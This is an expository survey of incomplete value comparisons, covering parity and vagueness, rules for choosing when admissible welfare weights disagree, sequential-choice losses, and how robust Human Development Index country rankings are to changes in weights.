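Elson defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle in *Incommensurability as vagueness* (2017), and argues that the view can explain most of the puzzling features of such comparisons. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that stipulation can settle vague cases but not these comparisons. If we decide to count a man with thinning hair as bald, no question remains about whether he is, but if we declare that a career in banking is better than one in interior design, we can still ask whether it is. The question also seems to stay open for welfare weights, since an official who sets r at 1 for convenience has not answered B's complaint that r should be higher.

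### Parity and permissible preferences

Chang believes that two items can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity and says that such items are "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo may be an example. Neither seems the better artist, but they do not seem equally good either, because a slightly better Mozart would still not be better than Michelangelo.

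Rabinowicz replies that this test does not exclude vagueness. We can check this with the first example in which an improvement left a pair unranked. There, x gave Ann 4 and Ben 1, and y gave them 2 and 3, so the totals are the same at equal weights. If each weighting is a sharpening, then it is not definitely false that x and y are equally good. Improving x slightly shows only that they are not definitely equal.

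Chang also argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable by using a chain of small steps. We can start with a sculptor who is clearly worse than Mozart and improve him little by little until we reach Michelangelo. If no small step can make two comparable artists incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that "comparable" is itself vague, so the argument resembles the paradox in which removing one grain at a time never turns a heap into a non-heap.

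*Modeling parity and incomparability* (Rabinowicz 2007) explains parity through preferences. One item is better than another if everybody ought to prefer it. The two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one, and incomparable if it is impermissible to prefer either one or to be indifferent between them. Rabinowicz represents this with a set of permissible preference orderings.

Joshua Gert had earlier proposed giving each item a range of permissible strengths of preference and comparing the ranges. One difficulty is that two ranges can overlap even when one option is better under every weighting. For example, if each person's welfare weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the total for (9, 3) ranges from 5 to 7, and the total for (9.1, 3.1) ranges from 5.1 to 7.1.

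If we treat each weighting as a permissible ordering, every pair that Sen's rule leaves unranked is on a par, since some weightings rank one option higher and some the other. No pair is incomparable, because each weighting gives a complete ranking. Rabinowicz's orderings can themselves leave pairs unranked, so his model, unlike Sen's, can represent cases such as a parent who must choose which child to save and perhaps ought neither to prefer one nor to be indifferent.

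The two approaches also differ at the edge of the weight set. If k = 2 and a change gives A a gain of 4 and B a loss of 2, the change raises the weighted total under every weighting except the one most favorable to B, which produces a tie. Sen's rule ranks the change as better, but Rabinowicz's definition does not, because indifference is also permissible.

If two options are on a par, looking for the better one is pointless, and two evaluators who prefer different options may both be reasoning correctly. This is plausible when they disagree about how much priority to give the worse-off, but less so when they disagree about how much pain a treatment relieves, since at least one of them may be wrong about the patient.

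### Counting the weightings that agree

Some unranked pairs seem closer to being ranked than others. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) compare Einstein's genius with that of Bach, Chopin, Schumann and Salieri. The comparison with Bach is very hard, but each later one is easier, and Einstein was clearly a greater genius than Salieri. They measure how close a pair is to being ranked by the share of permissible orderings that favour one item. If nearly all do, that item is "almost better" than the other.

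As Ann's gain rises from 1.5 to 3.5, a growing share of the weightings favours the change, even if no further facts could narrow the set of weights. Hard cases therefore have the gradation that Broome thought they lacked.

But "almost better" is not transitive. Suppose there are three people and only three admissible weightings, each of which doubles a different person's weight. The table shows the totals for four options.

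| Option (A, B, C) | A's weight doubled | B's weight doubled | C's weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| p: (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| q: (1, 3, 2) | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| r: (2, 1, 3) | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| p⁻: (2.9, 1.9, 0.9) | 8.6 | 7.6 | 6.6 |

Two of the three weightings rank q above p, two rank r above q, and two rank p⁻ above r, yet p⁻ is worse than p for everybody. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that longer sequences allow the same result with much larger majorities. With 101 options, 99 per cent of the orderings can favour each step even though every ordering ranks the last option below the first. Ranking a pair when nearly all the probability favours one option, as Roberts suggests, therefore cannot guarantee a transitive ranking.

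When there are infinitely many weightings, we also need a way to measure their shares. In the comparison of y with s, 67 per cent of the weightings favour y if we spread them evenly over the ratio of B's weight to A's. If we use the ratio of A's weight to B's instead, 89 per cent do. Spreading them evenly over the logarithm of either ratio gives the earlier figure of 79 per cent.

Hájek and Rabinowicz choose a measure that fits the value judgements we already accept. This makes those judgements consistent with one another, but the resulting shares cannot serve as independent evidence for them.

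### Completing the ranking with an expected weight

If one weighting is correct but unknown, we can assign probabilities to the candidate weightings and rank options by their expected totals. This requires only each person's expected weight, because the total is a sum of gains and losses multiplied by weights. The resulting ranking is complete and transitive, and it never reverses a ranking given by the intersection rule, because the expected weighting is an average of admissible ones.

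The main advantage of using expected weights is that a far-fetched weighting can no longer block a judgement by itself. Suppose that A's weight is 1 and that B's is 0.5, 1 or 2, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. B's expected weight is 1.125, so the expected total for y is 3 − 2 × 1.125 = 0.75, and y ranks above s, even though s would rank above y if B's weight were 2. Sen accepts expected values where we have reliable probabilities and accept the axioms behind the method.

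Probabilities for the ratio of two weights are not enough, however. Suppose that B's weight is equally likely to be half or twice A's, and that a change brings A a gain of 1.1 and B a loss of 1. Whether the weighted sum of these changes is positive or negative on average depends on whose weight we hold fixed.

| Held fixed | A's expected weight | B's expected weight | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
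| A's weight at 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.15 |
| B's weight at 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Sum of the weights at 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Under any single weighting, only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, but averaging combines totals from different weightings, so the sizes of the weights matter too. The first row is appropriate if we know what A's units are worth and are unsure only about B's, and the second if we know B's and are unsure only about A's. If we are unsure about both, we need probabilities for both weights on a common scale, which a weight set does not provide.

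If no weighting is correct, it makes no sense to assign each one a probability of being correct. Hájek and Rabinowicz say that their measure looks like a probability distribution but represents how much consideration each set of orderings deserves. An evaluator could still use it to calculate an average weighting. If the weight set is convex, that average is one of the permissible weightings, so the evaluator may adopt it but has no grounds for calling the others mistaken.

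Even when there is a correct weighting, the evidence may support only a range of probabilities. Suppose A's weight is 1, B's is either 0.5 or 2, and the probability of 2 is between 0.4 and 0.6. B's expected weight is then between 1.1 and 1.4. Applying the intersection rule to this narrower range ranks y above s, because A's gain of 3 exceeds B's largest weighted loss of 2.8. If A gained only 2.5, the pair would remain unranked until better evidence narrowed the range of probabilities.

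## Choosing when the admissible weights disagree

In the four-option example, an evaluator with k = 2 knows that x and z would both improve on the status quo s, but cannot rank them against each other. If only one can go ahead, somebody still has to choose. Better evidence may come too late or may not exist.

### Sen's case for maximal choice

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every available option, and maximal if no available option is better. Both x and z are maximal, but neither is optimal because neither is at least as good as the other. Options s and y are not maximal, since x is better than both.

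In *Reason and Justice*, Sen objects to the common belief that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until it finds a best option. Buridan's ass could not tell which haystack was best, but it could tell that either was better than starving, which was reason enough to eat. The same holds when two options can never be ranked. Ashraf may save either Nineveh or the thousand people, but has no reason to choose anything worse than both.

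Maximal options are also easier to find than optimal ones. Bradley proves in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that every finite set of options contains at least one maximal option if the relation "better than" has no cycles. We can start at any option and keep moving to a better one until there is none, and we must eventually stop because, without cycles, we never return to an earlier option. If the ranking is transitive and an optimal option exists, the maximal options are exactly the optimal ones, so we lose nothing by looking for maximal options instead.

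Some philosophers detect gaps in a ranking by slightly improving one option, as in the earlier example of x⁺ and y. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) study three such arguments in *Small amendment arguments* and conclude that they need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

Maximality can be too lenient, however. Suppose that Ann and Ben can have (10, 0), (0, 10) or (3.4, 3.4), and that their weights add up to 1, with each between 1/3 and 2/3. The third option has a higher weighted total than (10, 0) only if Ann's weight is below 0.34, which is true in 2 per cent of the range, but that is enough to leave the two unranked. By symmetry, the third option and (0, 10) are also unranked. The third option is therefore maximal, even though the better of the other two has a total at least 1.6 units higher under every weighting.

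Bradley therefore treats maximality as necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable choice. Similarly, a vegetarian rejects every dish with meat but may not find every other dish acceptable.

### Levi's stricter test

Isaac Levi proposed that an option must be best under at least one admissible weighting. In *Hard Choices*, he calls such options "admissible" and argues that a rational act need not be optimal. Changing the third option to (4, 4) shows how this test differs from Sen's.

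| Option (Ann, Ben) | Ann's weight 1/3 | Equal weights | Ann's weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 |
| (0, 10) | 6.67 | 5 | 3.33 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Option (4, 4) has a higher weighted total than (10, 0) if Ann's weight is below 0.4, and a higher one than (0, 10) if her weight is above 0.6. Neither alternative beats (4, 4) under every weighting, so it is maximal and passes Sen's test. But one of the alternatives always has a weighted total of at least 5, so (4, 4) is never best and fails Levi's test.

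Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, describes two leaders who must agree on a policy for the Iraq War. George most wants to stay the course, Tony most wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal between the two. They value the possible consequences in the same way but assign them different probabilities, which play the role of welfare weights here. Suppose each leader's best option scores 1 and his worst 0. If the phased withdrawal scores less than 0.5 with both, it is "second worst", and no weighted average of their views puts it first. If it scores at least 0.5 with both, it is "second best", and some weighted average does. The compromise between Ann and Ben has the same threshold, since (5, 5) would tie for best at equal weights.

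Levi's argument requires the averages to be admissible. Whether the weight set is convex does not affect the ranking, but it can change the result of this test. Suppose one member of a committee gives Ann a weight of 1/3 and the other gives her 2/3. Neither puts (6, 6) first, because each values another option at 6.67. But (6, 6) would be best at equal weights, which Levi counts as admissible, so he permits the compromise. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish also accept the test but do not require convexity, so they could forbid it.

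The test also depends on the menu. It permits (4, 4) if only one of the other two options is available. Lederman found the rule implausible because of this dependence, and Bradley also counts it against the rule. Levi accepts the dependence, and thinks that permitting second-worst options weakens the standards of rational choice too much.

A coin toss helps explain why the two tests disagree. If the evaluator can toss a coin, (4, 4) is no longer maximal, because the earlier toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), with its expected total of 5, beats it outright. Bradley notes that the two tests always agree when the menu includes every lottery over its options. So we can think of Levi's test as maximality for people who can draw lots. Someone who accepts Negative Dominance would deny that the coin toss is better than (4, 4), and so has less reason to adopt Levi's stricter test.

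There is also a case for (4, 4) if one weighting is correct but unknown. The evaluator knows that (4, 4) is not the best option, but its total cannot fall below 4, while either of the others might be worth only 3.33. People often buy insurance for the same reason, even though they know that some other choice will turn out to have been better.

### Keeping the status quo

Levi's test does not settle the choice between x and z, since each is best under some weighting. One way to settle it is to favour the status quo. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, develops a theory of choice under uncertainty with incomplete preferences and an "inertia assumption" that people accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. *Marginal Utility Matters* describes agents who similarly approve a change only if all their conflicting attitudes agree on it.

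For a society at s, this rule permits a move to x or z but does not choose between them. A society already at x or z must stay there, because neither is better than the other. Two societies with the same people, options and weight set can therefore have different policies permanently, only because they started with different ones.

The rule is attractive when change would cause large losses or people have built their lives around existing arrangements. But these are reasons to include the losses from change in the weighted totals. If the totals already include them, an extra preference for the status quo favours whoever gained from earlier decisions. Officials may also disagree about what the status quo is. If the government has announced z but not started work on it, either s or z could be considered the status quo.

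### The worst case and the largest regret

Two other rules use the whole weight set to choose one option. The worst-case rule, which Danan uses as a fallback, picks the option whose lowest weighted total is highest. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a given weighting is the difference between its weighted total and the highest total available under that weighting.

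The table applies both rules to the four options, with weights that add up to 1.

| Option | Lowest total, measured from s | Lowest total, measured from z | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | −2 | 2.5 |
| x | 0.4 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| y | −0.25 | −2.25 | 2.25 |
| z | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 |

For example, the weights least favourable to x are 1/5 for A and 2/5 each for B and C. A's gain of 6 then counts for 1.2 and B's loss of 2 for 0.8, for a net gain of 0.4. The worst-case rule therefore picks x when we measure welfare from s, but it picks z when we measure welfare from z.

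Moving the baseline from s to z subtracts 5 from B's utility in every option, adds 2 to C's and leaves A's unchanged. Under unit comparability this change of scale is harmless, and it does not affect the intersection rule. But the worst-case rule may use different weights for x and z, so the constants do not cancel.

When the baseline is itself an option and every alternative is worse than it or unranked against it, the worst-case rule chooses the baseline. This is because the baseline scores 0 under every weighting, while each alternative has a negative total under at least one. An evaluator who measures gains and losses from present circumstances may think of the rule as cautious about the weights, but in these cases it keeps the status quo, just as Bewley's inertia assumption does. To avoid this, the evaluator needs to compare people's levels of welfare or defend a particular baseline.

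Minimax regret avoids the problem because it compares options under one weighting at a time. If the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, z has a total of 2 and x has 0.5, so the regret for x is 1.5. If they are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, x has a total of 2 and z has 0.2, so the regret for z is 1.8. These are the largest regrets for x and z, whatever the baseline, so the rule picks x.

The choice under minimax regret can change when we add an option, however. Suppose we add v, which gives B a gain of 8 and C a loss of 6. Under the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, v has a total of 2.5, so the largest regret for x rises to 2. The largest regret is still 1.8 for z and is 2.8 for v, so the rule now selects z. A supporter of z could therefore win by proposing v, a more extreme version of z that the rule would never select from this menu. An added option can change the regrets of the others only if it is best under some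 admissible weighting, so an option that fails Levi's test never does.

The choice can also depend on how we scale the weights. If we fix A's weight at 1 instead of making the weights add up to 1, the largest regret is 6 for x and 4.5 for z, so the rule picks z even without v. The weights keep the same ratios, but their sizes also matter, as they do with expected weights. Making the weights add up to 1 at least treats everyone alike.

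When the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), both rules pick (4, 4), the only option that fails Levi's test. Its lowest total is 4, against 3.33 for the others, and its largest regret is 2.67, against 3.33. When only two options are available, minimax regret picks (10, 0) over (4, 4) and, by symmetry, (0, 10) over (4, 4). Bradley points out the same pattern in a set of bets, where an option that loses to each of two others in pairwise choices is chosen when all three are available.

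According to Bradley, Levi would use the worst case only to decide between options that had already passed his test. This combination also behaves oddly, since adding an option can make a rejected one permissible. With only (10, 0) and (4, 4) available, both pass, and the worst case favours (4, 4), so the evaluator must reject (10, 0). If (0, 10) is added, (4, 4) fails the test and (10, 0) becomes permissible.

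### Drawing lots

If x and z are on a par, the evaluator could choose between them by lottery. This gives A and C a chance of getting the plan they prefer and B a chance of getting the other. Giving x a 6/11 chance and z a 5/11 chance also reduces the largest expected regret to about 0.82, compared with 1.5 for choosing x outright. After the draw, however, society has either x or z, and the regret can be as large as if that plan had been chosen outright.

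A lottery over maximal options can be a poor choice. Options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) are all maximal, but a coin toss between the first two gives each person an expected 5 units, while (6, 6) gives each of them 6 for certain. Drawing from all three with equal chances raises each person's expectation only to 5.33. The evaluator should therefore compare the lottery with the other options before using it.

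### A fair procedure

The evaluator could also report that both x and z are maximal and leave the choice to a vote, a negotiation or an elected body. In a vote between x and z, A and C would choose x and B would choose z, so x would win two to one.

A vote ignores the size of gains and losses, but first ruling out options that are not maximal prevents some of the bad results. If B gained 500 units from z instead of 5, everyone would vote the same way, but z would rank above x under every admissible weighting, so x would be ruled out before the vote. Similarly, a vote between x and s would be a tie, with A in favour, B against and C unaffected, but every admissible weighting favours x, so s is ruled out.

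A vote is easiest to justify when the gap reflects disagreement about moral priorities. If the gap reflects missing evidence, more research would be better, because a majority has no special knowledge of how much pain a treatment relieves. Levi describes a form of joint deliberation that could include either a vote or more research. The parties first suspend judgement on whatever divides them and treat each other's views as permissible. They then investigate further if there is time, and otherwise choose from the options that their shared view permits.

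### A series of choices that ends in a loss

Over a series of choices, an evaluator who may pick any maximal option can end up, like Sartre's student, with something worse than an option they gave up earlier. Let x⁻ be a slightly worse version of x, in which A gains 5.9 instead of 6. Neither x nor x⁻ is ranked against z.

1. A town adopts x.
2. It has the chance to replace x with z. Neither is better, so it may do so, and it does.
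3. It has the chance to replace z with x⁻. Again neither is better, and it makes the change.

The town now has x⁻, which is worse for A than the plan it started with and no better for anyone else. Levi's test would not have prevented this, because when two options are unranked, each is best under some weighting. The town could repeat the process with worse and worse versions of x. These stay unranked against z until A's gain falls to 1.5, so A could lose almost three-quarters of the original benefit.

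Some philosophers conclude that rational preferences must be complete. If the town had a complete and transitive ranking and replaced x only with something at least as good, z would be at least as good as x, and so better than x⁻. The town would then refuse the last exchange.

The sequence does not force the town to lose anything, since it could have kept x or z. Defenders of completeness have a longer sequence that is meant to do so. Let x⁻⁻ be slightly worse than x⁻, and z⁻ slightly worse than z. The town knows that it will face up to four decisions:

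1. Take x⁻ and stop, or continue.
2. Take x⁻⁻ and stop, or continue.
3. Take z and stop, or continue.
4. Take either x or z⁻.

At the fourth decision, the town might choose z⁻. It can avoid that risk by taking z at the third, and it gives up nothing better than z by doing so. So if it continues past the second decision, it will get z. But z and x⁻⁻ are unranked, so it might take x⁻⁻ at the second decision, which it can avoid by taking x⁻ at the first. A town that always reasons this way ends up with x⁻, although it could have had x by declining the first three offers.

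This argument assumes that the town should protect itself against its own future choices, even those it could decide not to make. A town that intends to choose x at the end, and trusts itself to do so, does not need the precaution.

### Remembering and planning one's choices

*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay mainly about artificial agents, argues that such sequences support completeness only if we assume that the agents will not follow a suitable policy about their earlier choices, and that this assumption is probably false. One such policy is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. A town with this policy could still replace x with z, but would then refuse x⁻. In effect, it would rank z above every option worse than x. The more options it turned down, the more gaps in its ranking would close in practice.

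One objection is that x is no longer available when the town considers x⁻. The town must now choose between z and x⁻, and it is hard to see why having lost x should affect that choice. The policy may also lead to a bad choice if the gap was provisional. Suppose new evidence shows that B's weight is lower than the town had thought, so that x⁻ is better than z. Refusing x⁻ because the town once had x would add to the original mistake.

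The other reply is that the town can avoid the loss by planning. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) argues that agents who are competent at logic and mathematics can be led into a guaranteed loss only if they decide each issue separately. His examples are incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences, but the same reasoning applies to the town. If it chose between entire sequences at the start, it would compare ending with x, z and x⁻, and would never choose x⁻. In his view, foreseeing the offers is not enough if the town still leaves each decision until it arises.

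Deciding everything together takes effort, and a commitment made now may not control what happens later. Rabinowicz therefore treats these arguments as advice to satisfy the requirement if you are going to make your decisions separately. He thinks the advice is most compelling for decisions spread over time, because they are the hardest to unify. Levi held almost the opposite view, that only arguments about simultaneous decisions had a good claim to validity.

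Both replies are harder to apply to an institution whose officials change. A person usually remembers giving something up, but a new official may know nothing about x, which a predecessor abandoned ten years earlier. A register of rejected options would help if officials had to check each proposal against it. Planning is more difficult, because a legislature can usually repeal its predecessor's plans, and voters may have elected it to do so.

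Records would not help if successive officials favoured different weightings. Suppose the first official gives B twice the weight of A and C, and the next gives A and C twice the weight of B. The first thinks z better than x and so moves from x to z, and the second thinks x⁻ better than z and so moves from z to x⁻. Each change seems an improvement to the official who makes it, but together they leave A worse off and no one better off.

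Officials who keep the status quo unless a proposal beats it need to know only the current policy and the proposed one. They don't have to remember earlier policies or follow a long-term plan. If they all use the same weight set and accept only strict improvements, each new policy is better than all the earlier ones, because the ranking is transitive.

Their weight sets can differ, as long as they all share at least one weighting. No change can then lower the total under that weighting. Replacing x with x⁻ would lower it, so no series of changes could lead from x to x⁻. The two officials in the example share no weighting, which is why their changes can lead from x to x⁻.

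## How far country rankings depend on the weights in an index

An evaluator can also weight aspects of life, such as health, education and income, instead of people. Many organisations rank countries this way, combining each country's scores on several measures into a single number called a composite index. One country may be ahead of another under some weightings and behind under others, so we can again apply the intersection rule.

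### Building the Human Development Index

The best-known composite index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It gives equal weight to health, education and material living standards. The UNDP first converts each country's figures into scores from 0 to 1. A life expectancy of 20 years scores 0 and 85 years scores 1, so a country with a life expectancy of 72 scores 52/65, or 0.8. The education score combines the schooling adults have had with the schooling children can expect. The income score uses the logarithm of national income per person, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to the score.

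The HDI used to be the plain average of the three scores. Since 2010 it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, take logarithms to turn it back into a weighted sum:

ln HDI = ⅓ ln x₁ + ⅓ ln x₂ + ⅓ ln x₃

Under the geometric mean, the weights act on proportional differences between scores. Under the plain average, a rise in education from 0.4 to 0.5 makes up for a fall in health from 0.9 to 0.8. Under the geometric mean, the same 25% rise in education makes up for a 20% fall in health, from 0.9 to 0.72.

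*Aggregating the Human Development Index* objects that a gain in one dimension can still compensate for a loss in another. Like majority voting, its method of comparing countries ignores the size of the differences between them and can produce cycles.

The scales can also act as hidden weights. If the top of the life expectancy scale rose from 85 to 98 years, all differences between countries' health scores would shrink by a sixth. In a plain average, this would have the same effect on the ranking as cutting the weight on health by a sixth. In the geometric mean, it would lower every country's index in the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Moving the bottom of the scale could change the ranking in either version.

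### Disagreement about equal weights

People who compile indices often choose equal weights because they have no accepted basis for any others, though they usually acknowledge that the dimensions are unlikely to be equally important. Seth and McGillivray describe a long dispute over the HDI's weights. In 1991, Hopkins commented that the UNDP had taken the simplest option and the one likely to attract the least disagreement. Kelley argued in the same year for a higher weight on income, because income lets people choose among many other aspects of development. Twenty years later, Ravallion found it hard to believe that the UNDP had chosen the right weights at the first attempt and never needed to change them.

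Statistical methods can produce exact weights but do not settle this dispute. In *Measuring human development*, Pinar, Stengos and Topaloglou looked for the weighting under which human development looks best, and found that it gives education considerably more weight than income or life expectancy. Kelley could accept this finding about the data and still want more weight on income.

### How far the weights can move

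Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, measure how far we can move from the official weights before two countries change places. They mix the official weighting w₀ with any other weighting v:

w = (1 − r)w₀ + rv

Here v can be any list of non-negative weights that add up to 1, including one that puts all the weight on a single dimension. If r is 0, only the official weights are admissible, and if r is 1, every weighting is. We can think of 1 − r as the evaluator's confidence in the official weights. For any r, the admissible weightings are exactly those that give each dimension at least 1 − r times its official weight.

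Suppose that country X leads country Y by A under the official weights. Under the mixed weights, its lead is

(1 − r)A + r × (X's lead under v)

The v least favourable to X puts all the weight on the dimension in which X does worst relative to Y. Let m be X's score minus Y's in that dimension. If m is negative, X's smallest possible lead is (1 − r)A + rm, which is zero or more as long as r(A − m) ≤ A. The largest r at which the comparison survives is therefore

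r* = A/(A − m)

If m is zero or more, X does at least as well as Y in every dimension, so no weighting can put Y ahead, and r* is 1. This is the Pareto ranking applied to dimensions instead of people.

For example, suppose X scores (0.9, 0.7, 0.8) for health, education and income, and Y scores (0.8, 0.8, 0.7). X is 0.1 ahead in health and income and 0.1 behind in education. With equal weights, X's lead A is 0.1/3, or about 0.033. Its difference in education gives m = −0.1, so r* = 0.033/0.133 = 0.25. At r*, X and Y tie under the weighting least favourable to X, which is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25).

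For the current HDI, we use differences between logarithms. A is then about 0.039 and m about −0.134, so r* is about 0.23. Taking logarithms never changes which comparisons have an r* of 1, because it preserves the order of countries within each dimension.

### Other sets of weights

With three equally weighted dimensions, an r of 0.25 means that no weight can be more than twice another. A comparability bound of k = 2 sets the same limit but also allows weightings that r = 0.25 excludes, such as (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), in which health keeps less than three-quarters of its official weight. If X leads by 0.3 in health and trails by 0.1 in both education and income, A and m are the same as before, so r* is still 0.25. But X's advantages are only 1.5 times its disadvantages, so the comparison fails at k = 2. Because r* depends only on the official lead and the worst dimension, it can overstate how secure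 a ranking is when a country trails in several dimensions.

Seth and McGillivray also criticise the mixing method because evaluators may find it hard to say how confident they are in the official weights. They propose agreeing on a minimum and a maximum weight instead. If each weight must be between 1/6 and 1/2, the six extreme weightings to check are (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and its rearrangements. X scores at least as high as Y under all six in the first example, but not in the second. A minimum above zero also excludes weightings that ignore two of the three dimensions, which Seth and McGillivray think defeat the purpose of an index with several dimensions.

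Evaluators may be surer of some weights than others. Mexico's official poverty measure, for instance, gives income half the total weight. If everyone agreed on a weight of one-third for income in the first example, and disputed only how to divide the rest between health and education, r* would rise from 0.25 to 0.5.

In a revised paper with the same main title, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) show that any reasonable test of robustness is equivalent to requiring agreement across some set of weightings. They assume that the test produces a quasi-ordering, respects dominance in every dimension, and meets independence and continuity conditions similar to Harsanyi's. The theorem does not determine which set to use. They point out that Sen's partial comparability has the same structure, with people's utilities in place of countries' scores.

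### How robust the published rankings are

Foster and colleagues applied the test to the HDI for 2004, when it was still a plain average. The table shows some of their comparisons among the top ten countries.

| Comparison | Lead in HDI | Largest deficit in one dimension | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | None | 1 |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 0.031 (income) | 0.279 |
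| Norway over Iceland | 0.005 | 0.022 (health) | 0.195 |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | 0.037 (health) | 0.143 |
| Switzerland over the Netherlands | Under 0.001 | 0.041 (education) | 0.006 |

Australia and Ireland lead their rivals by the same margin, but Australia's lead holds under any weights. Ireland would fall behind Canada if the weight on health rose by 0.10, with half taken from education and half from income. Norway, which came first that year, would fall behind Iceland if the weight on health rose from a third to more than about 46 per cent, with the rest divided equally between education and income.

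Only four of the 45 pairs among these ten countries keep the same order under all weights. Six of the ten are maximal if we admit every weighting, since no other country does at least as well as any of them in all three dimensions. None of the nine pairs of neighbours in the list has an r* above 0.2.

The ranking as a whole is much more robust. Among all 177 countries, about 70 per cent of pairs keep the same order under every weighting, and about 92 per cent have an r* of at least 0.25. But most of these pairs are far apart in the ranking, while news reports tend to be about which country came first or moved up a few places. Foster and colleagues suggest publishing r* alongside an index, much as economists report statistical significance with their estimates.

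Cherchye, Ooghe and Van Puyenbroeck (2005) reached similar results by another method in *Robust human development rankings*, a working paper that led to a 2008 journal article. They took 2002 data for 176 countries and divided each figure by a benchmark for its dimension. With the median country's figures as benchmarks, one year of life expectancy counts as much as about $75 of annual GDP per person. They treated every benchmark between the 25th and 75th percentiles as reasonable, so this amount can be anywhere from $27 to $214. They then applied the generalised Lorenz test to each country's three scores instead of people's incomes.

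About 74 per cent of the HDI's pairwise rankings passed this test under every reasonable benchmark. In nearly all of these pairs, one country was ahead in every dimension, so narrowing the benchmarks to the middle half of countries added little. A weaker test requires only that some benchmark favours one country and none favours the other. It confirmed 93 per cent of the rankings and reversed 5 per cent.

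A smaller share of pairs passed the strict test when the countries were similar. Among 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only about a quarter of the pairs passed. Luxembourg did not rank above or below any of the others, because it had high income but low school enrolment.

Cherchye and colleagues conclude that the UNDP's division of countries into high, medium and low development is reasonably robust, although the full ranking is not. Under the strict test, every country in the high group ranked above every country in the low group. High-group countries ranked above medium-group countries in 85 per cent of pairs, and medium-group countries ranked above low-group countries in 90 per cent. Within the groups, the test ranked only 37 to 51 per cent of pairs.

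Someone still has to decide how wide the range of weights should be. In *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings*, Permanyer (2012) says that the choice of weights might involve deep ethical considerations, and measures how quickly the possible rankings diverge as the set of weights grows.

### The effect of correlation between dimensions

Foster and colleagues found that indices differ enormously in how many of their comparisons survive all weightings.

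| Index | Components | Pairs that hold under all weights |
|---|---|---|
| HDI, 1998 | 3 | 73.2% |
| HDI, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 2 | 47.4% |
| Index of Economic Freedom, 2008 | 10 | 6.5% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 6 | 4.2% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 10 | 1.5% |

The main reason is that countries with long life expectancy also tend to have good schooling and high incomes, so one country is often ahead of another in all three. Kendall's tau (τ) measures this correlation between two dimensions at a time. It is the share of country pairs that rank in the same order on both dimensions, minus the share that rank in opposite orders, and it runs from −1 to 1.

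If an index has only two components and no ties, the ranking of two countries is the same under all weights exactly when both components rank them in the same order. The share of country pairs for which this holds is (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the components. In the two-component version of the Environmental Performance Index, τ is about −0.05, so 47.4 per cent of pairs are ranked the same way under all weights.

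With more than two components, a comparison is robust only if all of them rank the two countries the same way, so the share of robust comparisons cannot exceed (τ + 1)/2 for the least correlated pair of components. In the 2004 HDI data, τ was 0.55 for health and education, 0.58 for education and income, and 0.66 for health and income. The upper limit was therefore about 78 per cent, and the actual share was 70 per cent. If the three dimensions had been unrelated, the expected share would have been 25 per cent. All three correlations were higher in the 1998 data, and so was the share of robust comparisons.

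The Environmental Performance Index becomes less robust when we divide it into more components because the new components often rank countries differently. The number of components alone does not affect robustness. If we include the education score twice and split its weight between the two copies, every comparison keeps the same r*.

Correlation has a less predictable effect when we allow only some weightings. Foster and colleagues give an example with four countries and two dimensions. They exchange scores between two countries so that one is ahead of the other in both dimensions. The number of pairs whose ranking holds under all weightings rises from two to three, but the number whose ranking holds at r = 0.4 falls from four to three, because the country that receives both higher scores is now too close to the two leading countries for a clear ranking.

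### Robust rankings and the right weights

High correlation between the components of an index reduces the effect of the weights on the ranking, so a robust ranking cannot show which weights are right. Suppose countries rank in the same order on health, education and income. Every weighting then gives the same ranking, including one that counts only education. Someone who thinks health is ten times as important as income would agree with someone who thinks the opposite about every pair of countries, but their agreement would not be evidence for equal weights.

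The weights matter again when a government has to choose between dimensions. Suppose a budget can raise a country's health score by 0.04 or its education score by 0.05. If the index is a weighted arithmetic average, equal weights favour education, but health is the better choice if its weight is more than 1.25 times that of education. This holds even if healthy countries usually have good schools, because the government can afford only one of the two programmes.

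The Pareto ranking leaves most policies unranked, while its counterpart for countries settles 70 per cent of HDI comparisons because the same countries tend to do well on every component of the index. We should therefore not expect a range of weights on people to settle as many disputes about policy as a range of weights on components settles comparisons between countries.

High correlation can also make an index redundant. McGillivray argued in 1991 that there was little point in combining the HDI's components if any one of them gave nearly the same ranking as the whole. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation McGillivray saw as a defect also makes the ranking robust. They suggest there may be a best compromise between robustness and redundancy, but do not say what it is.

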